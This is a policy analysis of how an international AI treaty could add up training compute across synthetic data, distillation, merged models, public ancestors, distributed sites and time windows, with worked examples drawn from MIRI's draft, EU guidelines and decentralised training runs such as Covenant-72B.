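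The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The exception is reasonable for text collected from the web, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could use 3×10^24 FLOP to generate text, publish it, and then train a model on it with 8×10^24 FLOP. Only the 8×10^24 would count, although the project used 1.1×10^25. Casper and colleagues suggest counting resources that the developer released recently, for example within six months before the project began. A treaty can omit the time limit, because developers know which data they generated.

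In **distillation**, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Counting only the compute used to generate that output misses most of the teacher's contribution. A teacher with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^21 FLOP to generate a billion tokens. If training it took 9×10^24 FLOP, generating the text took about one nine-thousandth as much.

The European Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model towards the model distilled from it. Its guidelines are not entirely consistent on this, because they also mention distillation as one of the steps a provider takes to develop a single model. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge concluded in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a smaller version of a large general-purpose model still qualifies as a general-purpose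 model.

Casper and colleagues want the compute used to train a teacher model to count towards the model that learns from it. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say that V3 learned heavily from DeepSeek-R1, another of the company's models, and that the reported figure excludes R1's training costs.

Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, offer two other solutions. One is to regulate the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold. The other is to lower the threshold by the same factor that learning from a teacher reduces the compute needed, which they estimate at up to about ten.

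These rules lead to different results. For example, a developer might use 9×10^24 FLOP to train a teacher model, 5×10^23 to generate text with it, and 2×10^24 to train a student model on that text.

| Rule | Amount compared | Limit | Student above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: teacher's training excluded | 2.5×10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| Casper and colleagues: teacher's training included | 1.15×10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
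| Pistillo and Villalobos: student regulated if the teacher exceeds the limit | 9×10^24 (teacher) | 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: limit lowered tenfold | 2.5×10^24 | 10^24 | Yes |

The evidence for the tenfold saving is mixed. In one experiment, the best student matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, a saving of two and a half times. Another student, MiniMA, needed 50 times less compute than the usual training. Several of the other examples measure the student's size rather than the compute used to train it. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the savings reported in two experiments were roughly 10 times, and 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier system but only two to five times for surpassing it.

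A fixed factor of ten would also apply whether the student learned almost everything from the teacher or almost nothing. If most developers use some text from other models, the lower limit would soon apply to nearly everyone. Counting the teacher's actual training compute avoids the need to estimate a factor.

Counting the teacher's computation towards the student can be too strict, because a student that merely imitates its teacher is less capable than a model trained with the combined amount. The developer in the example couldn't make a small, cheap version of a lawful model without exceeding the limit. The treaty could allow such versions by permit if tests show that the student is no more capable than the teacher. A general exemption would be risky, because a student that goes on learning can overtake its teacher and then teach the next model.

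When a developer buys answers from an unrelated company's model, it may not know how much compute was used to train that model. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate of the compute used to answer the queries. This rule is practical for ordinary purchases, but it gives a developer a reason to place the model that supplies the answers in a separate company.

### Expansion, merging and abandoned runs

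**Model expansion** means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train the larger version. If training the small model took 4×10^24 FLOP and training the larger one took another 5×10^24, the total is 9×10^24. The small model's compute should count because its weights are part of the larger one.

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the European threshold to 5×10^24, or more cautiously to 2×10^24, because expansion saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. In the experiments they cite, the saving depended on the method and the model. It was about 22 per cent for one version of GPT-2, an early language model, and 76 per cent for an image model. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the saving for a model near 10^25 could be quite different.

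Even if the range holds for large models, it is too wide for a legal rule. The 9×10^24 operations in the example would be equivalent to 1.1×10^25 of ordinary training if the saving were 20 per cent, and 3.8×10^25 if it were 76 per cent. Many other techniques also save compute, and adjusting for only some of them would be arbitrary. An aggregation rule should add up the operations actually performed. If training becomes more efficient generally, the treaty's members can lower the threshold for everyone.

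**Merging** combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them number by number. This step takes almost no compute. If only merging counted, a developer could train parts of a model separately and combine them with almost no compute counted towards the result. The European Commission therefore includes the compute used to train the original weights.

**Abandoned runs** are more contentious. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with 2×10^24 FLOP each, keeps the best and trains it with another 4×10^24. Training the final model's weights took 6×10^24 FLOP, but the whole project took 1.4×10^25. Casper and colleagues would use the larger figure because they consider the discarded versions part of the development process. The Commission doesn't count experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, but it doesn't directly discuss choosing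 between trained versions.

Choosing the best of five versions helps, but the chosen model was still trained with only 6×10^24 FLOP, not the full 1.4×10^25. A treaty that bans training above a threshold should therefore count only the 6×10^24 FLOP and require the developer to declare the other four versions. If the developer keeps their weights and later merges them into the model, their compute would count too. When a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the compute up to that copy counts, but the lost work after it doesn't.

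### Computation at the time of use

A trained model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each request, for example by trying several solutions and choosing one. In one coding test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, using a thousand times more compute per request had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in training compute. They estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, the gains continue beyond that range.

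They propose converting this extra compute into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of the standard 10^11, so they treat it as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase per request as three factors of ten, although it is four. They stress that the example is only illustrative and that the conversion varies between tasks.

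The compute used to run a trained model affects what it can do, but it fits poorly into a total for one model. Users may be able to choose a different amount for each request, so the same weights could cross the threshold from one request to the next. The amount is also unknown during training, when a ban has to take effect, and running the model does not change its weights. A treaty meant to restrict this compute should do so through a separate rule on how people use models. However, if a developer records the answers and trains a model on them, the compute used to generate them counts as compute for synthetic data.

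### Adding up a model's lineage

The sum covers the model's lineage, meaning the model itself and the earlier models from which its weights or training data derive. In mathematical terms,

C(M) = Σ c(r), for every run r in the lineage of M

where C(M) is the total for model M and c(r) is the compute of a single run, including the generation of data for it. Each run appears only once, even if its results reached the model by several routes.

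For example, a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, trains two branches from it with 1.5×10^24 FLOP each, and merges the branches. The table shows the totals in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Its own training | Total with each ancestor counted once | Total from adding the parents' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Branch A | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Branch B | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
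| Merged model | Almost 0 | 9 | 15 |

The correct total for the merged model is 9×10^24, which is below the threshold. Adding the totals of the two branches counts the base model twice, which gives 1.5×10^25 and wrongly puts the merged model above the threshold. Before the merger, the base model's training counts in full towards each branch, but neither branch's further training counts towards the other.

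To apply the formula, the developer gives every run an identifying number and records the run's compute and the numbers of the earlier runs it builds on. For a merged model, the developer combines the lists of earlier runs and removes duplicates. If the records don't show whether two earlier runs are the same, an inspector can count both. This gives developers a good reason to keep complete records, because proving that the two are the same run lowers the total.

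### When different stages have different limits

Adding up all the compute isn't enough if the treaty sets different limits for different kinds of training. The MIRI draft, for instance, bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer could use 70 per cent of the first allowance and 50 per cent of the second without exceeding either.

The EU's Seveso III directive, a law of 2012 on preventing major industrial accidents, solves a similar problem for sites that store several dangerous substances. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit and adds the fractions:

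q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is the limit for that substance. If the sum reaches one, the rules apply even if every substance is below its own limit. With limits of 10 tonnes for one toxic gas and 50 tonnes for another, a site with 6 tonnes of the first and 25 tonnes of the second has a sum of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The directive requires separate sums for dangers to health, physical dangers such as explosions, and dangers to the environment.

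For a model with 7×10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 5×10^22 of fine-tuning, the calculation is

(7×10^23 / 10^24) + (5×10^22 / 10^23) = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2

The model is over the combined limit. A plain sum would give 7.5×10^23, well below 10^24, because it counts fine-tuning operations the same as any others. The fractions give fine-tuning operations ten times the weight, in line with the treaty's limits.

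The boundary between the stages matters because the developer could lower the sum to 0.75 by relabeling the fine-tuning as pre-training. The treaty therefore has to define the two stages by something an inspector can check, such as the data or the training method. If that proves too difficult, a single limit for all training is safer.

The method is also strict towards developers near one limit. A model at 95 per cent of the pre-training limit has room for less than 5×10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning. Drafters who think that is too little should raise the limits instead of abandoning the sum.

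### A de minimis rule with a cap

A de minimis rule for compute can follow the chemical treaty's 2009 rule for mixtures by exempting the smallest amounts unconditionally and the next range only under conditions. The version below uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Size of a contribution | Share of the threshold | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^21 FLOP | Up to 0.01% | Exempt; the developer only estimates the total of all such contributions |
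| Above 10^21 and up to 10^23 FLOP | Up to 1% | Exempt; the developer records each one |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 1% | Always counts |

Both exemptions apply only while the exempt contributions in a model's lineage total no more than 5×10^23 FLOP (5 per cent of the threshold). Once they exceed that amount, all of them count, including the earlier ones. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s need about 18 hours for 10^21 FLOP and 73 days for 10^23, so most small projects do not have to calculate anything under the rule.

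Without the cap, a developer could train a model with 1.8 times the threshold by making 200 contributions, each 0.9 per cent of the threshold, and its official total would remain zero. With the cap, the first five contributions total 4.5 per cent and are exempt. The sixth raises the total to 5.4 per cent, which exceeds the cap, so all six count, as do the remaining 194.

The rule lets a model exceed the threshold by at most 5 per cent. If even this excess is unacceptable, the treaty could set the legal limit at 9.5×10^24 FLOP. Developers need to keep a running total, because once the exempt contributions pass the cap, all of them count. A model with 9.6×10^24 FLOP of counted training and five exempt contributions of 9×10^22 FLOP is below the threshold, but a sixth contribution of the same size raises its count to 1.01×10^25 FLOP.

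The exemption must depend on the total compute used to train an ancestor, not the compute used to pass on its knowledge. Otherwise the teacher that used 10^21 FLOP to generate a billion tokens would qualify as a trivial contribution, even though its own training took 9×10^24 FLOP.

### Models with a public ancestor

Many developers start from someone else's published model, and web text increasingly contains the output of earlier models. If the compute used to train all these earlier models counts, a student who adapts a public model on a few chips could be responsible for a total above 10^25 FLOP. Critics can reasonably object that such a rule would cover nearly everyone, and that many developers couldn't reconstruct the history of their models.

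Casper and colleagues would answer this objection by excluding models and data that a developer gets free from others. They argue that the records are often incomplete and that a public model is already available to everyone. They suggest still counting the developer's own recent releases, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then continue training it as if it came from someone else.

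The exclusion is hard to avoid for public text, but for public weights it leaves too large a gap in a treaty that limits total compute. One laboratory could publish a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, and an unconnected laboratory could train it with another 9×10^24. The resulting model would have used 1.8×10^25 FLOP, but its official total would include only the second laboratory's half. If the second laboratory published its model too, a third could train it further, with the count starting again from zero.

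A better solution is to count the compute used to train public weights but apply the treaty's duties only to developers whose own contribution exceeds the de minimis cap. A student who adds 10^20 FLOP to a public model falls below the cap and has nothing to report, even if the original model is above the treaty threshold. A company that adds 4×10^24 FLOP to a public model trained with 7×10^24 FLOP must count both, for a total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The cap applies separately to each line of descent, so thousands of people can adapt the same public model without using up one another's allowance.

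The body that administers the treaty could publish a register with a compute figure for every large public model, so that developers could look up the figure instead of working it out themselves. Where the original developer has disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens, the 6ND formula gives a reasonable estimate. For other models, the body would have to set a default figure, which should be high enough that the original developer gains nothing by keeping the real figure secret.

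## Adding compute across sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention can tie a plant site to one place because pipes, tanks and shared utilities connect its plants. Large training runs used to be tied to one place too, because their chips had to exchange results several times a second over cables that only a single data centre could provide.

Electricity was one reason for developers to spread training runs across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between them. The paper calls this distributed training because one organisation coordinates all the sites. It uses "decentralised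 training" for runs in which many independent owners contribute chips without central coordination.

### From constant to occasional exchange

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the groups average their corrections and all apply the result, so the copies stay identical. To do this, they must exchange a number for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. The 235,000 exchanges in the run would take about 5,000 years.

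Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes it, each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, and only then do the sites combine what they have learned. In its simplest form the update is

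θ_new = θ_old − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the shared model before the local steps, θ_m the copy at site m afterwards, M the number of sites, and α a setting for how far to move. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and four sites arrive at 5.2, 5.4, 5.0 and 5.6. With α = 1 the new value is their average, 5.3. All four sites then continue from 5.3.

With 500 local steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example fall to about ten. That is still too slow, so developers also compress the updates or send them while the chips keep working.

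Under an aggregation rule, the model's total training compute is the sum over all the sites, because every site ends up with a model that contains the work of all the others.

### What developers have trained this way

| Run | Parameters | Most participants at once | Local steps between exchanges | Computing time between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo (2024) | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 67.5 minutes |
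| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 14 | 100 | 38 minutes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 20 | 30 | 20 minutes |

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) demonstrated the method with machines on different continents. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes its model as the first 10-billion-parameter model trained globally. Epoch AI estimates that the training used about 6×10^22 FLOP.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run about eight times larger. By the 6ND formula, its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens come to about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection, and they could join or leave without anyone's approval. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so an exchange took only 70 seconds after each 20 minutes of computing. The finished model scored about as well as Llama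 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two developers used different data, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much the method reduces quality.

At least 70 participants contributed to the run. If they had contributed equally, each would have performed about 7×10^21 FLOP, which is below even the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. The whole run was 48 times that threshold.

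Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, loosens the connection between sites further, so that no site waits for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready, combines them and sends the result back. If a site fails, the rest carry on. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which existing connections between data centres can often provide.

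The evidence on how much efficiency is lost by splitting a run across sites is mixed. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight wastes a third of the compute, so a run of 3×10^25 FLOP would achieve what 2×10^25 achieves at one site. It estimates a sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites by extending the same trend. Google's team found almost no loss with eight groups of chips. Average test scores were 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 for ordinary training. But the largest run for which its paper gives both size and token count, 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used 3×10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of a threshold of 10^25. This uncertainty is another reason to count the operations performed, without a discount for dispersed runs.

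### Four tests for linking sites

A treaty could add together the compute at two sites if they are close to each other, share a fast connection, are directed by the same organisation, or work on the same model. The table applies each test to four cases with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The amounts should be added together only in the two cases with a single model.

| Case | Distance | Bandwidth | Common control | Same model |
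|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm trains one model at four distant sites with slow links, 7.5×10^24 FLOP at each | Misses it | Misses it | Adds | Adds |
| Two unrelated laboratories on one campus train separate models, 6×10^24 each | Adds wrongly | Keeps apart | Keeps apart | Keeps apart |
| One firm trains two unrelated models at distant sites with a fast link, 6×10^24 each | Keeps apart | Adds wrongly | Adds wrongly | Keeps apart |
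| Twenty independent owners train one model over the internet, 6×10^23 each | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Adds |

Distance is the easiest criterion to check, because satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and an inspector needs no access to anyone's software. But the drafters have to choose a radius, and a developer can build just outside it. A distance test made sense for chemical plants because moving an unfinished chemical between towns is slow and visible, but it suits AI training less well because model updates travel between towns in seconds or minutes.

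Installed **bandwidth** is also a physical fact that an inspector can check by examining network equipment and cables, and traffic records show how much of it a site uses. But it is hard to choose the bandwidth limit above which sites should be linked. In Google's simulations of eight data centres, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s. A limit of 100 Gbit/s would miss the Decoupled DiLoCo run, while a limit of 0.5 Gbit/s would link almost any two data centres that exchange backups or customer data.

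Traffic can still give an inspector leads. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a group of chips sends and receives, and which addresses it communicates with. They add that this is hard unless cloud providers share information, and that developers could probably disguise the patterns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a more direct approach, limiting how many chips can connect to one another. That would restrict large clusters, but it wouldn't help with small clusters that exchange updates over the ordinary internet.

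The **common control** test covers distant sites of the same developer, regardless of how they are connected. An inspector would look at who issues the run's instructions, who can stop it and who receives the finished weights. The evidence is in contracts, access rights and staff records, so this test depends much more on cooperation than the first two.

Military exercises provide a precedent. The Vienna Document of 2011 is a set of confidence-building rules adopted by the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A state must give the others 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and must invite observers if there are at least 13,000. Troops count together if they take part in the same exercise under a single operational command. Before the exercise Zapad 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the level for observers.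 Several Western governments thought the real number was far higher, and some spoke of up to 100,000. They suspected Russia of presenting parts of one large exercise as separate activities, which Russia denied.

The dispute shows that a control test proves little when the state being checked describes its own chain of command. Outsiders could see troops moving at the same time in neighbouring regions, but not whose orders they were following. A developer could likewise appoint a separate manager for each of its four sites and declare four projects. A treaty that uses the test should therefore let inspectors infer common control from facts such as shared training code or a shared schedule, even if the sites have separate organisation charts.

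Volunteer runs are harder to cover, but they usually have more central direction than they appear to. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised. In the Covenant-72B run, anyone could contribute chips, but a program called a validator scored the updates and selected which ones to use. The developers also changed the learning rate partway through when progress slowed. Someone was therefore directing the run without controlling the participants' hardware. A treaty that defines control as control over the training process, rather than over buildings or chips, would cover a run of this kind.

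**Working on the same model** is the only test that gives the right answer in all four cases. Its weakness is that an inspector at one site sees only part of the training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that, in general, a measurement of training activity is complete only if the inspector knows how the cluster was configured and which devices belonged to it. Otherwise a developer can report some devices and leave out the rest.

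The training software already keeps much of the necessary information. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update, because the central program gives more weight to sites that have processed more. An inspector can convert the token counts into FLOP with the 6ND formula. The system also logs events in enough detail for engineers to replay a run, which would let an inspector check a sample of the reports.

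The weights are also evidence of whether two sites are training the same model. If the sites regularly combine their copies, their weights will be nearly the same, which wouldn't happen if they trained separate models from different starting points. The treaty shouldn't require the copies to be identical, because Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, so the copies differ slightly at any given moment.

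### What to add once the sites are linked

The legal test for adding compute across sites should be whether they contributed to the same model. Proximity, fast links and common control are better used as reasons to investigate. If any of these applies to two large sites, the operators should have to show what each site trained. This requires some paperwork, but it avoids adding together the totals of two laboratories that share a campus and train different models.

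The sum may also need to include sites that never update the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, some machines generate attempts at a task while others use the results for training. More than 800 machines contributed attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model, and generation used four times as much compute as training, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a developer that used 2.5×10^24 FLOP at its training site would have used another 10^25 elsewhere. An inspector who counted only the training site would report a fifth of the 1.25×10^25 total.

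Including rejected updates can lead to overcounting. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, but the validator used updates from only 16.9 of them. Counting everyone's work would raise the total by 44 per cent, which would take a model with 8×10^24 FLOP of accepted work to 1.16×10^25 FLOP. The rejected work did not go into the weights, so it should be left out, like a discarded version of a model. But an inspector who measures chip activity will find the larger figure, so the operator should have to document the difference.

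The list of sites can also change during a run. In one experiment, Google intermittently raised the number of groups from four to as many as 16 to use spare capacity. A declaration filed before training starts could be out of date within days, so the treaty should require the operator to report each new site when it joins.

### MIRI's definition of a cluster

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed wording so far on linking chips in different places. Its rule concerns capacity and determines which groups of chips must be registered and monitored. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the combined bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A cluster must be registered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

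Three servers with eight H100s each form a cluster of 24 if they are in one building, and the cluster needs registration even if three unrelated firms own the servers. If the servers are in different towns, with slow links between them and separate tasks, each counts alone and none needs registration. If they begin to train a model together, the last condition makes them a cluster again. The same condition would have covered INTELLECT-1, whose 14 participants had 112 H100s at the peak but only eight at each site.

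The bandwidth condition needs tighter drafting because the definition refers to the sum of the bandwidth between distinct machines without explaining how to calculate that sum. Suppose four sites each have a 5 Gbit/s connection. Adding the connections gives 20 Gbit/s, which is below the limit. But four sites form six pairs, and if each pair can communicate at 5 Gbit/s, adding the pairs gives 30 Gbit/s, which is above it. The draft also doesn't define "co-located", although one of its examples refers to servers in the same building.

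The condition about joint workloads covers low-communication training, but it also covers two small servers that share the work of answering customers' questions. This breadth may be deliberate, because inspectors can't easily tell from outside what a workload is. The rules could exempt such services with little downside once monitoring can reliably distinguish them from training.

A separate provision closes an obvious way around the definition by barring owners of small, unmonitored groups of chips from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. The draft thus treats moving chips between sites much as it treats connecting them by a network.

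The draft has no rule about sites for its limits on total compute. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, wherever that happens. This seems to cover a run at four sites, but a developer could argue that each site optimises its own copy and therefore conducts its own run. In DiLoCo, each site does optimise its own copy between exchanges. The draft would remove the ambiguity by adding that copies of a model that exchange updates, directly or through an intermediary, are one model, and that all training of those copies is one run.

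### The memory limit of April 2026

The original definition forbade unregistered clusters from training a model together, but a ban is of little use if nobody can detect violations. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (9 April 2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They considered ordinary connections too slow to be practical for training. Low-communication methods weaken that assumption, and the owner of a small group of chips could always deny that it was part of anything larger.

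The amendment adds a limit on memory. A cluster must now be registered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have 1,280 GB in total.

The chips that train a model need enough memory to hold its parameters, along with the corrections and other running values for each parameter. In the usual form of low-communication training, every site needs enough memory for a complete copy. The old rule allowed a site to have a lot of memory if its chips were slow. Suppose a chip had half the speed of an H100 and the same memory. An owner could keep 32 of them unregistered under the old rule, with a total of 2,560 GB, but only 16 under the new rule.

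A feasibility study by the post's author led to the change. The study drew on published experiments and a simulation of larger runs. The author estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. The estimate extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried, and the full study had not yet been published when the post appeared.

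A government determined to break the treaty might accept double the cost, so the post goes too far in describing the loophole as closed. The number of sites is a more serious obstacle, because every site adds another chance of discovery. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found, independently of the others, the probability that all stayed hidden would be 37 per cent for 1,000 sites and below 1 per cent for 5,000. Real discoveries aren't independent, since one technician may know about many sites, but that makes a large network even harder to keep secret. The memory limit is mainly useful in combination with the whistleblowers, chip registries and inspections that MIRI also relies on.

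By design, the limit leaves small groups of modern chips unregistered. A participant in INTELLECT-1 would still fall below both limits when counted alone, because its eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. A participant in Covenant-72B would exceed at least one limit, because its eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s.

For clarity, the drafters should also state two separate limits, each with its own unit. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing capacity, so "memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" makes sense only with the figure of 1,280 GB that follows.

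### Does decentralised training defeat thresholds?

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in autumn 2024, Dean Ball argued that training across several sites might undermine compute thresholds. He considered proposals that would require data centres to verify the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. He thought it would be obvious to anyone who wanted to avoid such a rule that they could split the run into three or four pieces, or perhaps millions, and stay below the limit at each facility. He expected the technology to improve because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it. Large companies could pool their data centres, universities could combine their few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers could get more out of the chips still available to them under American export controls.

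Ball didn't know whether developers could divide a run among data centres with different owners, how many facilities they could use, or whether different types of chip could work together. He thought a run on millions of personal devices was unlikely.

In 2025, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and the firms that rent out chips know who their large customers are. Training across many sites is also less efficient, as the companies' continued preference for giant data centres suggests. The article adds that anyone who used many small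 sites would still need large amounts of new fibre-optic cable, whose construction is hard to hide.

Parts of both arguments are now out of date. Covenant-72B answered Ball's question about different owners, and Google has trained models on two generations of its chips at once. Both results are well below the frontier, but they give his view some support. The argument about new cables is now much weaker for low-communication training, because Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed no more than 5 Gbit/s and Covenant-72B used ordinary internet connections. The article itself warned that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges and might make dispersal easier, and INTELLECT-2 supports that.

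The argument about ownership has held up better. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where developers can use chips but not how many they need. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that decentralised projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

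A treaty threshold can be far below the compute used in frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, so another year of twentyfold growth would bring a decentralised run close to a threshold set there. That growth would require more chips. With all 20 places filled, the Covenant-72B participants processed about 240 million tokens per round, or 10^20 FLOP in 21 minutes, and at that pace they would need four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for the network's speed is about eleven times higher and would cut this to roughly four months, but it doesn't fit the batch size and timing that Lidin and colleagues report. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak speed that would yield 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days of training, if its mixed hardware were as good at training as at simulating proteins.

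Ball's objection is decisive against a threshold that applies to each facility separately, but it is much weaker against one that applies to the model, because splitting the run doesn't change the total that counts toward the threshold. Finding all the sites is still difficult, but the concentration of chips in a few firms makes it much easier. That concentration helps less if the threshold is as low as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP, since the Covenant-72B run used almost half that much compute on chips from at least 70 participants.

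## Adding compute over time

A run at the pace of the Covenant-72B volunteers would need about four years to reach 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who counts each calendar year separately would find roughly 2.5×10^24 FLOP a year and never see a total near the threshold. A treaty therefore has to specify how far back the inspector must count. A model's own total has to include all of its earlier training, because the effects of that training remain in the weights.

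A treaty may also limit the training compute that a site or firm uses within a look-back window. Without the window, every training site would eventually exceed the limit just by staying in business. The limit is useful because inspectors can often measure how much training a site did before they know which models the work was for. A firm that exceeds it should have to show which model each portion of the compute went into. Exceeding the limit shouldn't be a violation in itself, because the firm may have trained many small, unrelated models.

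### Calendar years and rolling windows

Suppose a firm uses 8×10^24 FLOP from October to December and the same amount from January to March. Each calendar year's total is below 10^25, but the firm has used 1.6×10^25 FLOP in six months.

A rolling window closes this gap. Each day, the inspector adds up the compute used in the previous twelve months, even if they span two calendar years. If the firm trains at an even pace from January, its rolling total passes 10^25 on about 23 January, because the previous quarter's 8×10^24 still counts in full. The firm needs only a daily log and a running sum that adds each new day and drops the oldest.

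A rolling window also leaves a gap if it is too short. With a twelve-month window, a firm could use 9.9×10^24 FLOP in each of three short bursts, a year apart. It would use 2.97×10^25 FLOP in little more than two years without the rolling total ever passing 10^25. The window has to be at least as long as a developer might reasonably spend on one model.

### The longest run worth doing

*The longest training run*, a 2022 analysis by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), offers a way to estimate that length. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start. An early start gives the chips more time to work, but a later start allows the developer to buy better chips. If hardware improves at a steady rate g, the compute per dollar from a run that starts at time s and ends at date D is

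F(s) = H₀ × e^(gs) × (D − s)

where H₀ is the computing rate that a dollar buys at time zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives D − s = 1/g, the length at which waiting any longer costs as much running time as it gains in better chips. Better software and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates join the sum:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware efficiency, g_S that of software efficiency and g_I that of spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so if software becomes three times as efficient each year, g_S = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

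*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) applies the formula to a world where current trends continue and to one with restrictions like those in the MIRI draft.

| | Hardware | Software | Spending | Sum of logarithms | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| Restricted development | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 740 days |

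In the restricted world, a developer with a one-year run gains about 4 per cent in effective compute by waiting a month but loses 8 per cent of the running time, so it should start earlier. With a three-year run, waiting a month still gains about 4 per cent but loses less than 3 per cent of the running time, so the developer should start later. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts about two years.

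A stricter treaty therefore needs a longer window. A twelve-month window is more than twice as long as the longest run on current trends, but only half as long as the longest run under the restrictions. If a treaty stopped progress completely, as the MIRI draft intends, the sum would be zero and no window would be long enough. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The growth rates under the restrictions come from correspondence with the draft's authors and are assumptions, since the restrictions don't exist yet.

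### How far the result depends on the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. All growth factors are per year.

| Starting point | Change | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends (4.5 months) | Hardware 1.49 | 4.4 months |
| | Software 2 | 5.3 months |
| | Software 6 | 3.6 months |
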